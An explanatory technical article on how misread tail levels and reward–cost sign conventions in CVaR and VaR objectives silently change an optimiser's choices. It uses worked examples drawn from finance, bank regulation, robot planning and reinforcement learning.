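# Convention errors in risk parameters: misread tail levels and reward–cost signs, and how to catch them

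## What a risk parameter tells an optimiser

An optimiser is a procedure, almost always a program, that searches a set of possible decisions for the one with the best score. The decision might be the make-up of an investment portfolio, the speed of a robot or the whole behaviour of a trained controller. When outcomes are uncertain, each decision has a range of possible results, which must be reduced to one score. A risk parameter is a number that sets how heavily the bad results count in that score. Typical values are 0.05 and 0.95. Either value can refer to the worst 5% of outcomes or the worst 95%, because authors and software libraries define the number differently. A convention error occurs when a person sets the number under one convention and the program applies another, or when one part of a system treats as a gain what another part treats as a loss.

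A reward is an outcome where higher is better, and a cost is one where lower is better. Flipping the sign turns one into the other.

### What an average hides

Most optimisers maximise the average reward or minimise the average cost. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, describe this as the most widely adopted criterion for sequential decision problems. The average is a poor safety target, as Majumdar and Pavone (2017) illustrate in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* by asking whether a passenger in a self-driving car would be happy to learn that the car does not crash on average.

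A small example shows the trouble. Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route with twenty equally likely rewards:

−60, −20, −20, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 13, 14, 14, 15, 15, 16, 17

The twenty runs on the fast route add up to 100, so the average is 5. A slow route earns 4 every time. An optimiser that maximises the average therefore sends the robot down the fast route, even though one run in twenty ends at −60, which might stand for a collision. The average includes the collision, but seventeen good runs more than offset it.

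Something similar may have happened in the simulated robot trials in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026), where cost was the number of time steps a robot spent too close to an obstacle. The controller with the lowest average cost (1.17) collided in 4.0% of runs. Another controller, trained to limit its worst costs, had a higher average cost (1.52) but collided in 1.7% of runs. Collision rates varied by about five percentage points between training runs, so the difference between the two controllers is suggestive at best.

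Planning for the single worst outcome is the opposite extreme, and it is too cautious. Majumdar and Pavone point out that a car whose only goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. A risk parameter sets a point between these extremes.

### Quantiles, VaR and CVaR

A distribution is the set of possible outcomes together with the probability of each. A quantile marks a position in it. The quantile of an outcome $Z$ at level $u$ is the smallest value that has at least a share $u$ of the outcomes at or below it:

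$$Q_Z(u) = \min\{z : P(Z \le z) \ge u\}$$

On the fast route, 5% of the rewards are at or below −60 and 15% are at or below −20, so the quantile at level 0.10 is −20.

For a reward $R$, the worst tail is the low end. Write $q$ for the tail mass, the share of outcomes that counts as the tail. Value at risk (VaR) is the outcome where the tail begins, and conditional value at risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, is the average outcome inside it:

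$$\mathrm{VaR}_q(R) = Q_R(q), \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_q(R) = \frac{1}{q}\int_0^q Q_R(u)\,du$$

*Return Capping* (2025), a paper on training systems to improve their worst runs, gives the same pair of formulas. For a list of outcomes, CVaR can be computed without calculus by sorting the list and averaging the worst share $q$. With $q = 0.10$, the tail holds two of the twenty rewards, −60 and −20, so VaR is −20 and CVaR is −40.

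| Tail mass $q$ | Outcomes in the tail | CVaR of the fast route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | −60 |
| 0.10 | 2 | −40 |
| 0.25 | 5 | −17.8 |
| 0.50 | 10 | −4.1 |
| 1.00 | 20 | 5 (the average) |

For a cost the worst tail is the high end. Flipping the signs above gives costs of 60, 20, 20, −5 and so on down to −17, where a negative cost is a gain. It is common here to state the confidence level $c = 1 - q$ instead of the tail mass. With $L$ for the cost,

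$$\mathrm{VaR}_c(L) = Q_L(c), \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_c(L) = \frac{1}{1-c}\int_c^1 Q_L(u)\,du$$

At $c = 0.90$, the fast route has a VaR of 20 and a CVaR of 40. Oliveira's draft textbook chapter, *VaR, CVaR and Downside Risk Assessment* (2026), follows the same convention. For a bell-shaped cost with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, it gives a VaR of about 132.9 and a CVaR of about 141.2 at $c = 0.95$. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) also averages the upper tail of costs, but its formula uses the tail mass rather than $c$.

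A CVaR of 40 in costs and a CVaR of −40 in rewards describe the same two runs. Converting between them is routine. For instance, *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) defines risk on control tasks as negative return, computes CVaR on that, and then flips the sign again so that a higher reported figure is better.

Checking code against a short list of outcomes can mislead, because many texts define CVaR as the average of every outcome at or beyond VaR. That definition is exact for smooth distributions, but on the fast route it includes both of the −20s, which gives a 15% tail and an average of −33.3. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, explain how to fix this by counting only as much of the tied outcome as is needed to reach the chosen tail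 level.

Unlike VaR, CVaR accounts for how severe the outcomes beyond the quantile are. If the −60 were −6,000, VaR at $q = 0.10$ would stay at −20, but CVaR would drop to −3,010. Sarykalin and colleagues give the example of option positions with a very small chance of an enormous loss, which VaR can miss altogether. They also note that VaR can lead to better decisions when the tail is poorly modelled, because CVaR estimates depend heavily on the rarest data.

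### Averse, neutral and seeking

A certain reward of 5 and one random draw from the fast route have the same average, so a choice between them depends only on the spread. A risk-averse person takes the certain 5, a risk-neutral person is indifferent, and a risk-seeking person takes the draw. Similarly, an optimiser's objective is risk-averse if it penalises spread, risk-neutral if it ignores spread, and risk-seeking if it favours spread.

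In CVaR, the tail level $q$ sets how risk-averse the objective is. At $q = 0.10$ the draw scores −40, so the optimiser would accept any certain reward above −40 in its place, including the 4 of the slow route. A designer may well want less caution than this, and can get it by raising $q$. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) states that, for rewards, lower levels mean more caution, with level 0 giving the worst possible outcome and level 1 the plain average. No value of $q$ makes the objective risk-seeking as long as CVaR averages the worst outcomes, because their average cannot exceed the average of all outcomes.

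As Oliveira stresses, CVaR only summarises a distribution until somebody builds it into a decision rule. One such rule minimises the average loss plus $\lambda$ times CVaR, where $\lambda$ sets the weight on the tail. The finished system's attitude to risk therefore depends on the tail level, the weight, which end of the distribution the formula averages, and whether the program maximises or minimises the result.

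### Where people use these parameters

Portfolio choice is the original setting. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, define the loss on a portfolio as the negative of its return and look for the portfolio with the smallest CVaR among those that meet a required average return. Their main contribution is a formula that ordinary optimisation software can handle:

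$$\mathrm{CVaR}_c(L) = \min_u \left\{ u + \frac{1}{1-c}\, E\big[\max(L-u,\,0)\big] \right\}$$

Here $E$ stands for the average, and the best threshold $u$ is VaR. On the fast route, with $c = 0.90$ and $u = 20$, only the cost of 60 exceeds the threshold. The excess is 40 in one run out of twenty, so the average excess is 2. Dividing by 0.10 gives 20, and adding $u$ gives 40, as before. Inside the optimiser, the parameter sets the multiplier on excess losses, which is 10 at a level of 0.90, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99, the three levels that Rockafellar and Uryasev call common.

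They also prove that if losses are normally distributed and the return requirement binds, the portfolio with the smallest CVaR at any level from 0.5 upwards also has the smallest variance. Running a program on such data therefore cannot show whether it is working at 0.90 or at 0.99.

In bank regulation, the parameter helps set how much capital a bank must hold against trading losses. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standard, requires expected shortfall at the 97.5th percentile, which covers the worst 2.5% of outcomes. For losses from defaults, it requires VaR at 99.9% over one year, but acknowledges that banks cannot robustly check a model at that level against past results. The shift towards expected shortfall is still under way. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework*, issued jointly with two other US agencies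 in March 2026, would replace a VaR-based measure of market risk with one based on expected shortfall. In the European Union, new market-risk rules are due to start on 1 January 2027, and the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* (June 2026) softens them for the first three years.

Robots use the same measures for decisions made within seconds. The planner in *RCSP* (2026) simulates many possible futures for each velocity command and scores the command by its average progress towards the goal, minus a multiple of the CVaR of the danger along the way. A command that looks acceptable on average scores poorly if its worst futures contain collisions. *TravSUITE* (2026), a system for off-road driving, changes the risk level during the drive. It raises the level by a small step when the vehicle exceeds a set speed and lowers it when the vehicle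 is barely moving, so that caution increases with speed.

In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent acts, receives a reward at each step, and gradually adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase the return, the total reward over an episode. Replacing the average return with CVaR makes the training risk-averse. According to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026), people do this in safety-critical applications to prevent rare catastrophes. This complicates the algorithm because the CVaR of a whole episode does not break down into one score per step, and the classical solution gives the agent an extra running quantity to track.

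Constrained reinforcement learning measures task performance and danger separately. The agent maximises its return while keeping a cost under a budget $b$. In the common version, the budget applies to the average cost. The risk-averse version requires $\mathrm{CVaR}_c(L) \le b$, so the average cost over the worst episodes must also stay within the budget.

He and colleagues trained the same navigation robot with this kind of constraint at three confidence levels. In simulation, it collided in 12.0% of runs at 0.1, 10.0% at 0.5 and 1.7% at 0.9. The trials used only five training runs per setting and ten fixed pairs of start and goal, so the exact rates deserve little weight, though the gap between 0.1 and 0.9 is large. The robot was more cautious at 0.9 but also reached its goal more often (98.3% of runs against 86.0%). On a physical robot, the 0.9 policy collided in 8.0% of runs. He and colleagues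 note that some other papers write 0.1 for the setting they call 0.9.

### Silent errors

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) uses the term "silent bugs" for faults that make a program behave wrongly without a crash or error message. They are hard to find automatically because the right output depends on the function's purpose and the data it receives, so no universal test of correctness exists. Mature software has them too. *TTrace* (2025), which presents a tool for checking large-scale model training, reports three new silent bugs in current releases of two widely used training packages, and NVIDIA confirmed all three. The tool also caught older bugs, including some that fed wrongly scaled inputs into a calculation.

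Bugs like those tend to make a model less accurate, which somebody may eventually notice, but a wrong risk attitude may not worsen any figure that people usually watch. The robot on the fast route averages 5 and the robot on the slow route averages 4, so a team that tracks average reward would see the reckless robot as the better one. Testing may not reveal the problem either, because ten trial runs of the fast route have about a 60% chance of missing the −60 outcome.

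Such a mistake is a safety problem, even though the code does exactly what its author wrote, because the parameter was the safety measure. Someone decided that the system should guard against its worst 5% of outcomes, and the running system does not. An optimiser compares many decisions, and under the wrong criterion it will systematically pick those that gain a little on ordinary days by accepting an occasional disaster. The configuration file still lists CVaR and a plausible number, so operators have reason to believe the protection is in place and may do without other safeguards.

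## What each mistake makes the system choose

A misread convention can remove a system's caution, make it seek risk, or make it choose the worst available result. Four options with known odds are enough to distinguish these effects. Safe always gives a reward of 6. Crash gives 10 with probability 0.95 and −50 otherwise. Lottery gives 30 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. Dud always gives −60.

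| Option | Average | Average of worst 5% | Average of worst 95% | Average of best 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Crash | 7 | −50 | 6.84 | 10 |
| Lottery | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Dud | −60 | −60 | −60 | −60 |

Suppose the designer wants to maximise the average of the worst 5%. The optimiser should then pick Safe, at 6.

With a level error, the optimiser reads a tail mass as a confidence level, or the reverse. It then averages the worst 95% of outcomes instead of the worst 5%, and picks Crash, by 6.84 to 6. An optimiser that ignored risk altogether would also pick Crash, by 7 to 6. With a tail-side error, the optimiser averages the best outcomes instead of the worst and picks Lottery. With a sign error, it treats a reward as a cost, or optimises in the wrong direction, and picks Dud, which has the lowest figure in every column.

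The 6.84 is the average over the worst 95% of Crash's outcomes. That 95% consists of the 5% chance of −50 and 90 of the 95 percentage points of probability at 10, so the average is (0.05 × −50 + 0.90 × 10) / 0.95.

### Four choices behind the objective

Anyone who writes a CVaR objective settles four matters, often without noticing that they are separate:

1. Are high outcomes good or bad? The answer fixes which end of the distribution is the worst tail.
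2. Is the number a tail mass or a confidence level? The worst 5% is 0.05 in one case and 0.95 in the other.
3. Does the function return an outcome or a positive risk figure? Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, define both. Their tail mean for Crash is −50, and their expected shortfall is the same quantity with the sign flipped, 50.
4. Does the optimiser maximise or minimise what the function returns?

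Published papers use different conventions. In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) work with rewards, define α as the tail mass, and treat CVaR as an outcome to maximise. In *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014) work with costs, define α as the confidence level, and minimise the average cost while keeping the cost's CVaR below a limit. The worst 5% is therefore α = 0.05 in the first paper and α = 0.95 in the second.

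Whether a paper uses costs or rewards does not determine whether it writes the worst 5% as 0.95 or 0.05. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) uses costs, but its α is the tail mass, so the worst 5% is α = 0.05. The parameter's name is not a reliable guide either. Both *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) and *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022) call α a confidence level, but as α approaches 1, CVaR becomes the plain average under the 2024 definition and the largest possible value under the 2022 one. A single paper can also mix the two readings, as *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does in two neighbouring formulas.

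### Which mistakes cancel

We assume for now that the program correctly uses a level of 5%. The other three choices allow eight settings. The table shows what each does when the data are the rewards of the four options.

| End of the rewards averaged | Function returns | Optimiser | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | the average | maximises | Safe |
| Lowest | minus the average | minimises | Safe |
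| Lowest | the average | minimises | Dud |
| Lowest | minus the average | maximises | Dud |
| Highest | the average | maximises | Lottery |
| Highest | minus the average | minimises | Lottery |
| Highest | the average | minimises | Dud |
| Highest | minus the average | maximises | Dud |

Minimising a positive risk figure is the same as maximising the tail outcome, so an error in the sign of the function's output cancels an error in the direction of optimisation. Suppose a function returns 50 for Crash when it is documented to return −50, and the optimiser minimises when it is specified to maximise. The system picks Safe, so nobody has reason to look for a fault. If a maintainer later corrects only one of the faults, the system picks Dud.

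Neither of the other mistakes can cancel out averaging the wrong end, because this mistake changes which outcomes enter the average, and a later change of sign can't restore the missing ones. For example, suppose a program built for costs receives rewards. It averages the highest values, minimises the result and picks Dud. This failure is hard to miss, and the obvious fix is to change "minimise" to "maximise". The system then picks Lottery. Its average reward has risen from −60 to 1.5, so the fix appears to have worked, but the system now seeks risk when the designer wanted it to be cautious.

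Converting from rewards to costs correctly takes several changes. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) negates the reward, averages the quantiles from a level well above 0.5 up to 1, and minimises the result. At a level of 0.95, the four options score −6, 50, 0 and 60, in the order of the first table, so the procedure picks Safe, which has the lowest score. The objective needs all of these changes, even though each one looks like an error to someone used to reward conventions. Without the negation, the same procedure picks Dud, and with a level of 0.05 instead of 0.95, it picks Crash.

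Acerbi and Tasche write the VaR of a reward as either minus its quantile at level α or the quantile of the negated reward at level 1 − α. For VaR, then, negating the data and replacing 0.05 with 0.95 only changes the notation. But CVaR also depends on which side of the quantile the function averages. If a programmer negates the rewards and changes the level but leaves the function averaging the low end, the result is the average of the best 95% of outcomes. Minimising that average picks Crash.

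Adding a level error to the eight settings in the table changes both Safe results and both Lottery results to Crash and leaves the Dud results unchanged. Of the sixteen possible settings, two result in Safe, two in Lottery, four in Crash and eight in Dud. These counts do not show how often each failure occurs, because programmers do not choose settings at random.

### Why a level error lands near the average

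A designer can make a level error by entering a tail mass of 0.05 in a program that takes a confidence level, or a confidence level of 0.95 in a program that takes a tail mass. Either way, the program averages the worst 95% of outcomes instead of the worst 5%.

To see how close this is to the plain average, write $q$ for the intended tail mass, $\mu$ for the mean reward, $B$ for the average of the best share $q$, and $M$ for the misread objective, which is the average of the worst $1-q$. The best $q$ and the worst $1-q$ together make up the whole distribution, so

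$$\mu = (1-q)\,M + q\,B$$

Solving for $M$ and subtracting it from the mean gives

$$\mu - M = \frac{q}{1-q}\,(B - \mu)$$

For Crash, $B$ is 10 and $\mu$ is 7. Multiplying the gap of 3 by 0.05/0.95 gives 0.16, and subtracting that from 7 gives the 6.84 found earlier. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018) split the mean in the same way in one of their proofs in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*. For costs the direction reverses, and the misread objective exceeds the average cost by $q/(1-q)$ times the gap between the average cost and the average of the lowest costs.

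When $q$ is small, so is the multiplier, and the misread objective is only slightly below the mean unless the best outcomes are extraordinarily good. The worst outcomes appear on the right-hand side only through the mean, so the optimiser gives a disaster about as much weight as it would if it ignored risk. With $q = 0.05$, the intended objective gives each outcome in the worst 5% twenty times its natural weight ($1/q$), while the misread one gives it about 1.05 times ($1/(1-q)$), a 19-fold difference.

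The same factor of 19 appears in the risk penalty, which is the amount by which the objective falls short of the mean. For a normal distribution, the formula in Norton and colleagues puts the average of the worst fraction $q$ of outcomes at $f(z)/q$ standard deviations below the mean, where $f$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $z$ is its quantile at $q$. At $q = 0.05$ the height is 0.103, so the penalty is $0.103/0.05 = 2.06$ standard deviations. A level error changes only the divisor, to 0.95, which reduces the penalty to 0.11 standard deviations.

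| Intended tail mass | Intended penalty (standard deviations) | Penalty after a level error | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.03 | 99 |
| 0.025 | 2.34 | 0.06 | 39 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 0.11 | 19 |
| 0.10 | 1.75 | 0.19 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 0.42 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |

The people who ask for the most caution therefore lose the most. At the Basel Committee's 2.5%, the factor would be 39.

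The factor of 19 holds for any distribution whose good and bad tails are mirror images, not just the normal, because the gap from the mean to the best 5% then equals the gap from the mean to the worst 5%. One example is the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with heavier tails, and the multiplier appears explicitly in the CVaR formula that Norton and colleagues derive for it.

Skewed distributions behave differently. Writing $W$ for the average of the worst share $q$, the general reduction factor is

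$$\frac{1-q}{q} \times \frac{\mu - W}{B - \mu}$$

For costs that follow an exponential distribution, which has a long tail only on the bad side, the penalty shrinks by a factor of about 58, by the formulas in Norton and colleagues. For Crash it drops from 57 to 0.16, a factor of 361. For Lottery, where all the spread is on the good side, it stays at 1.5. A level error therefore does the most damage where gains are capped and disasters are rare and severe, which are the conditions that lead people to use CVaR.

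The same thing happens with the delivery robot from the introduction. With the intended objective, its fast route scores −60 and its slow route scores 4. With a level error, the fast route scores 4.37, so the robot takes it.

The misread objective is still sensitive to disaster, but only about as much as an average is. A system using it would choose Safe if Crash's bad outcome were worse than −66, while a risk-neutral optimiser would switch at −70. Under the intended objective, the system rejects Crash for any bad outcome below 6.

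A level error can also make the system too cautious. Someone who wants only mild caution and sets a tail mass of 0.95 may get a system that considers only the worst 5% of outcomes, and so gives up reward for protection nobody asked for. This error is much less dangerous than the opposite one, and probably easier to notice, because the average reward falls.

### What the loss of protection looks like in experiments

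Rigter and colleagues tested planners on a betting game. The player starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds, at odds that are unknown but probably favourable. Over 2,000 games, a planner that maximised the average finished with 59.36 on average and 0.00 in the worst 3% of games. Their own planner, set to protect the worst 3%, learned to bet almost nothing and finished with 10.00 on average and 9.98 in the worst 3%.

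They did not run a planner at 0.97, the level that results from misreading 0.03, but the derivation above shows roughly what it would prefer. Nobody can finish this game with more than 70. Under the misread objective, the average-maximising planner would therefore score at least 59.03, within about 0.33 of its average, while the cautious one would score roughly 10. Results were similar for a simulated car. The average-maximising planner earned 50.16 overall and 5.56 in the worst 3% of trips, while the cautious planner earned 29.56 and 23.51.

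Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct comparison for language models in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned a small model to maximise the average score of its worst responses, with a separate training run for each of several tail masses. Their aim was to compare these fixed models with one that lets the user adjust the level, but the tail masses included 0.1 and 0.9, the two values that a level error swaps. Higher scores are better on all three benchmarks, which measure harmlessness (Safe-RLHF), positive sentiment in film reviews (IMDB) and lack of toxicity (RealToxicityPrompts).

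| Benchmark | Worst 20%, trained at 0.1 | Worst 20%, trained at 0.9 | Worst 80%, trained at 0.1 | Worst 80%, trained at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF | 8.48 | 5.57 | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| IMDB | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.086 | −0.094 |

On the harmlessness benchmark, training at 0.9 instead of 0.1 lowers the score for the worst fifth of responses by 2.91 points, but lowers the score for the worst 80% by only 0.40. Toxicity nearly triples in the worst fifth and barely changes in the worst 80%. On film reviews, the model trained at the wrong level scores better on the broader measure. That result is weak because the IMDB scores vary by about 0.25 between training runs. The harmlessness scores vary by about 0.2, far less than the 2.91-point drop. The model is tiny by current standards and automated classifiers did the scoring, so the sizes of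 these effects may not carry over to larger systems. As the derivation predicts, most of the damage is in the tail, and a team monitoring something close to the average would see little of it.

### Why 0.5 hides the error

At $q = 0.5$ the tail mass and the confidence level are equal, so a program that misreads the parameter computes the same objective as one that reads it correctly, for every distribution. Of the three levels that He and colleagues tried on their robot, a level error would swap 0.1 and 0.9 and leave 0.5 unchanged.

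Values near 0.5 are not much better. For tail masses of 0.05 and above, the worst-$q$ average of Crash is $10 - 3/q$, which beats Safe's 6 only when $q$ exceeds 0.75. If the designer intends a tail mass between 0.25 and 0.5, the system therefore picks Safe under either reading, even though the scores differ. So the four options can serve as a software test only at some levels.

### When a mistake reverses the goal

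Misreading the tail level cannot make a system risk-seeking, because the program still averages outcomes starting from the worst. At most, the error reduces the penalty for spread to nearly zero, which removes the protection the designer wanted. The system still prefers more reward to less.

A tail-side error turns the risk penalty into a bonus, because the average of the best 5% is never below the mean and grows as outcomes spread out. The optimiser chooses Lottery over Safe, giving up 4.5 units of average reward for a small chance of 30. Losses outside that 5% don't affect the score, so Crash would still score 10 if its bad outcome were −5,000 instead of −50.

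This error is hard to detect because some people deliberately choose the same objective. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) defines both ordinary CVaR and an "optimistic" version that averages the top of the distribution. It gives the search for new mathematical algorithms as a use for the optimistic version, because one exceptional result is very valuable and poor ones can be discarded. *Reinforcement Logic Rule Learning for Temporal Point Processes* (2023) maximises the average of the top share of rewards for a similar reason, since the goal is to find the best-fitting rules rather than typical ones. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains language models on the upper tail because users often draw many answers and keep the best.

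Lottery is a sensible choice for somebody who can play it twenty times and keep only the best result, since they have a 64% chance of ending up with 30. A delivery robot cannot discard its collisions. The code for the two purposes may be identical, so a reviewer who reads only the code cannot tell a deliberate search for exceptional results from a safety system that averages the wrong tail.

A sign error goes further and makes the system prefer bad outcomes to good ones. It is easy to make in prose as well as in code. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) says a risk-averse method "seeks to minimize" the lower-tail average of returns, but a method that literally did this would choose Dud. When CVaR is the whole objective, the results are usually bad enough to notice.

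A sign error is easier to overlook when CVaR is only one term of the objective, as in the robot planner *RCSP*. Suppose the objective is the average reward minus 0.1 times expected shortfall. Safe then scores 6.6 and Crash scores 2. Now let the function return the tail outcome, −50, where the programmer expects 50. Subtracting a negative number adds to the score, so Crash rises to 12, Safe falls to 5.4, and the system picks Crash, whose average reward of 7 looks healthy. If the bad outcome worsened to −100, Crash's score would rise further, to 14.5. The sign error therefore makes the system score larger disasters higher, whereas a level error would make it ignore them.

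Constraints make the mistakes even harder to tell apart. In the constrained form that Chow and Ghavamzadeh use, with the limit on CVaR set at 0, Safe passes with a CVaR of −6 in costs and Crash fails with 50, so the system picks Safe. A level error lowers Crash's CVaR to −6.84 and a tail-side error lowers it to −10, so Crash passes in both cases. If the function returns tail rewards where the constraint requires costs, Crash passes at −50 and Safe fails at 6.

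In all three cases the optimiser picks Crash, because Crash has the lowest average cost of the options that pass. The part of the program that optimises performance works correctly throughout, and the average reward is 7, one unit more than with the correct system.

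## How papers and fields define the tail level

Most conventions in use today go back to finance papers from 1999 to 2002. These papers differ on whether a high number is a gain or a loss, and on whether the level measures the tail or everything outside it. Reinforcement learning researchers later adopted both options on each point, so all four combinations are now in print, often with the same symbol and name for the level.

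### Payoffs and losses

In the 1990s some banks described VaR as a frequency, and Glasserman (1999) reproduces two examples. Chase set its VaR at the daily loss that it expected to exceed with "a 1 in 100 chance". Goldman Sachs described a common regulatory version as the capital a firm should expect to lose no more than once in a hundred two-week periods. With this wording, readers are unlikely to mistake a loss for a gain or a rare event for a common one. Both mistakes become easier when a writer shortens the phrase to one number, which can be 0.01 or 0.99, and applies it to a list that may hold profits or losses.

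Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and called measures with all four "coherent". They work with payoffs, so losses are negative. One of the properties makes this visible. In the notation of Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, it reads

$$\rho(X+a) = \rho(X) - a$$

where $X$ is the profit or loss on a portfolio, $\rho$ is its risk and $a$ is a fixed sum of money. Adding 10 in cash lowers the risk by 10. This suits a regulator, because $\rho(X)$ is then the amount of cash that would bring the portfolio's risk down to zero.

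Rockafellar later wrote axioms for losses, which Sarykalin and colleagues reproduce, and under these the risk of a constant $C$ is $C$. The constant 10 therefore has a risk of −10 under the 1999 axioms, where it is a gain, and a risk of 10 under Rockafellar's, where it is a loss. Both sets of axioms define a "coherent" measure, so a reader cannot infer the sign from that word.

Artzner and colleagues also defined a tail average. Apart from a discount factor, it is

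$$\mathrm{TCE}^{\alpha}(X) = -E\big[X \mid X \le x^{(\alpha)}\big]$$

where $x^{(\alpha)}$ is the quantile of the payoff at level $\alpha$. The formula averages the payoffs at or below the quantile and flips the sign, so that a loss comes out as a positive figure. Here $\alpha$ is small, such as 0.05.

Rockafellar and Uryasev chose the opposite sign and the opposite number. They write $f(x,y)$ for the loss from decision $x$ in circumstances $y$, $p(y)$ for the probability density of those circumstances, and $\Psi(x,\alpha)$ for the probability that the loss is at most $\alpha$. Their VaR and CVaR are

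$$\alpha_\beta(x) = \min\{\alpha : \Psi(x,\alpha) \ge \beta\}$$

$$\phi_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{1-\beta}\int_{f(x,y)\,\ge\,\alpha_\beta(x)} f(x,y)\,p(y)\,dy$$

The level is $\beta$, and the worst 5% corresponds to $\beta = 0.95$. This is convenient because the level matches the percentile, so VaR at 0.95 is the 95th percentile of the losses. Losses also suit a minimisation problem, and the paper uses the same sign convention throughout. In its worked example, with monthly returns on three assets, the requirement that the portfolio earn at least 0.011 on average becomes an upper limit of −0.011 on the average loss.

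Papers also use the same Greek letters for different quantities. In Rockafellar and Uryasev, $\alpha$ is an amount of loss and $\beta$ is the level. Chow and Ghavamzadeh take their CVaR formula from that work, but use $\alpha$ for the level and $\beta$ for the largest CVaR allowed. A programmer who copies "β = 0.95" from the first paper into code for the second sets the CVaR limit to 0.95 and leaves the level unset.

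### Counting the worst cases

Acerbi and Tasche arrived at a small number by starting from a question in plain language. In their 2001 paper they point out that VaR gives the minimum loss in the worst A% of cases, and argue that a risk manager would more naturally ask for the "expected loss incurred in the A% worst cases". They set $\alpha = A\%$ and answer the question from $n$ outcomes by averaging the lowest $w$, where $w$ is $n\alpha$ rounded down, and flipping the sign:

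$$ES_n^{(\alpha)}(X) = -\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=1}^{w} X_{i:n}$$

Here $X_{i:n}$ is the $i$-th smallest outcome. With 1,000 outcomes and $\alpha = 0.05$, the formula averages the lowest 50. For a full distribution, the result is the negative of the reward CVaR from the introduction. The level is the share of cases averaged, and $1-\alpha$ appears nowhere. Acerbi and Tasche preferred the name "Expected A% Shortfall" to CVaR because it matches the question.

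Acerbi and Tasche called a small tail level, such as 0.05, a confidence level, both in 2001 and in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* a year later. In the later paper they prove that risk increases as the level falls, so a "confidence level" of 0.05 is strict. Sarykalin and colleagues use the same term for the quantile level of the loss distribution, where 0.05 means almost no caution.

The 2002 paper shows how awkward the notation can be even for specialists. It defines VaR at level $\alpha$ as the smallest amount that the loss stays within with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and then concedes that this is "not really comprehensible when said with words". It also contains a model conversion. The mathematician Georg Pflug had written CVaR for a loss $Y$ and a high level $c$ as

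$$\inf_a\left\{a + \frac{E[(Y-a)^+]}{1-c}\right\}$$

where $(Y-a)^+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds $a$. To express this in payoffs and tail mass, replace $Y$ with $-X$, $a$ with $-s$ and $1-c$ with $\alpha$:

$$\inf_s\left\{\frac{E[(X-s)^-]}{\alpha} - s\right\}$$

where $(X-s)^-$ is the amount by which the payoff falls short of $s$. The option Crash from the previous section, which pays 10 with probability 0.95 and −50 otherwise, shows that it works. At $s = 10$ the average shortfall is 0.05 × 60 = 3. Dividing by 0.05 gives 60, and subtracting 10 gives 50, the correct loss in the worst 5%. If the programmer changes the signs but forgets the level, the divisor becomes 0.95 and the result is −6.84, which is the level error again.

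### Insurers and bank regulators

Hardy, in *An Introduction to Risk Measures for Actuarial Applications*, notes that actuaries often work with loss distributions, while bankers conventionally use profits. An actuary may model the total losses under a policy or a portfolio of policies. Higher values of that total are worse, so actuaries tend to use a high level. A presentation from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2018) defines tail value at risk (TVaR), the actuarial name for CVaR, as the average of the worst $1-p$ fraction of outcomes. This is the CVaR of a cost from the introduction, with $p$ as the confidence level. With 10,000 simulated events and $p = 0.99$, VaR is the 100th largest loss and TVaR is the average of the largest 100. Privault gives the same definition in lecture notes on financial risk.

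The measure's name varies by regulator. According to *What's in a tail?* (2025), an article from the actuarial consultancy Milliman, the Basel rules call it expected shortfall, Bermuda and Switzerland call it TVaR, and North American insurers use "conditional tail expectation". Readers can't infer the tail level from any of these names. Acerbi and Tasche use "expected shortfall" with a small $\alpha$, but the Basel standard, which the Bank for International Settlements publishes, uses the same name with "a 97.5th percentile, one-tailed confidence level".

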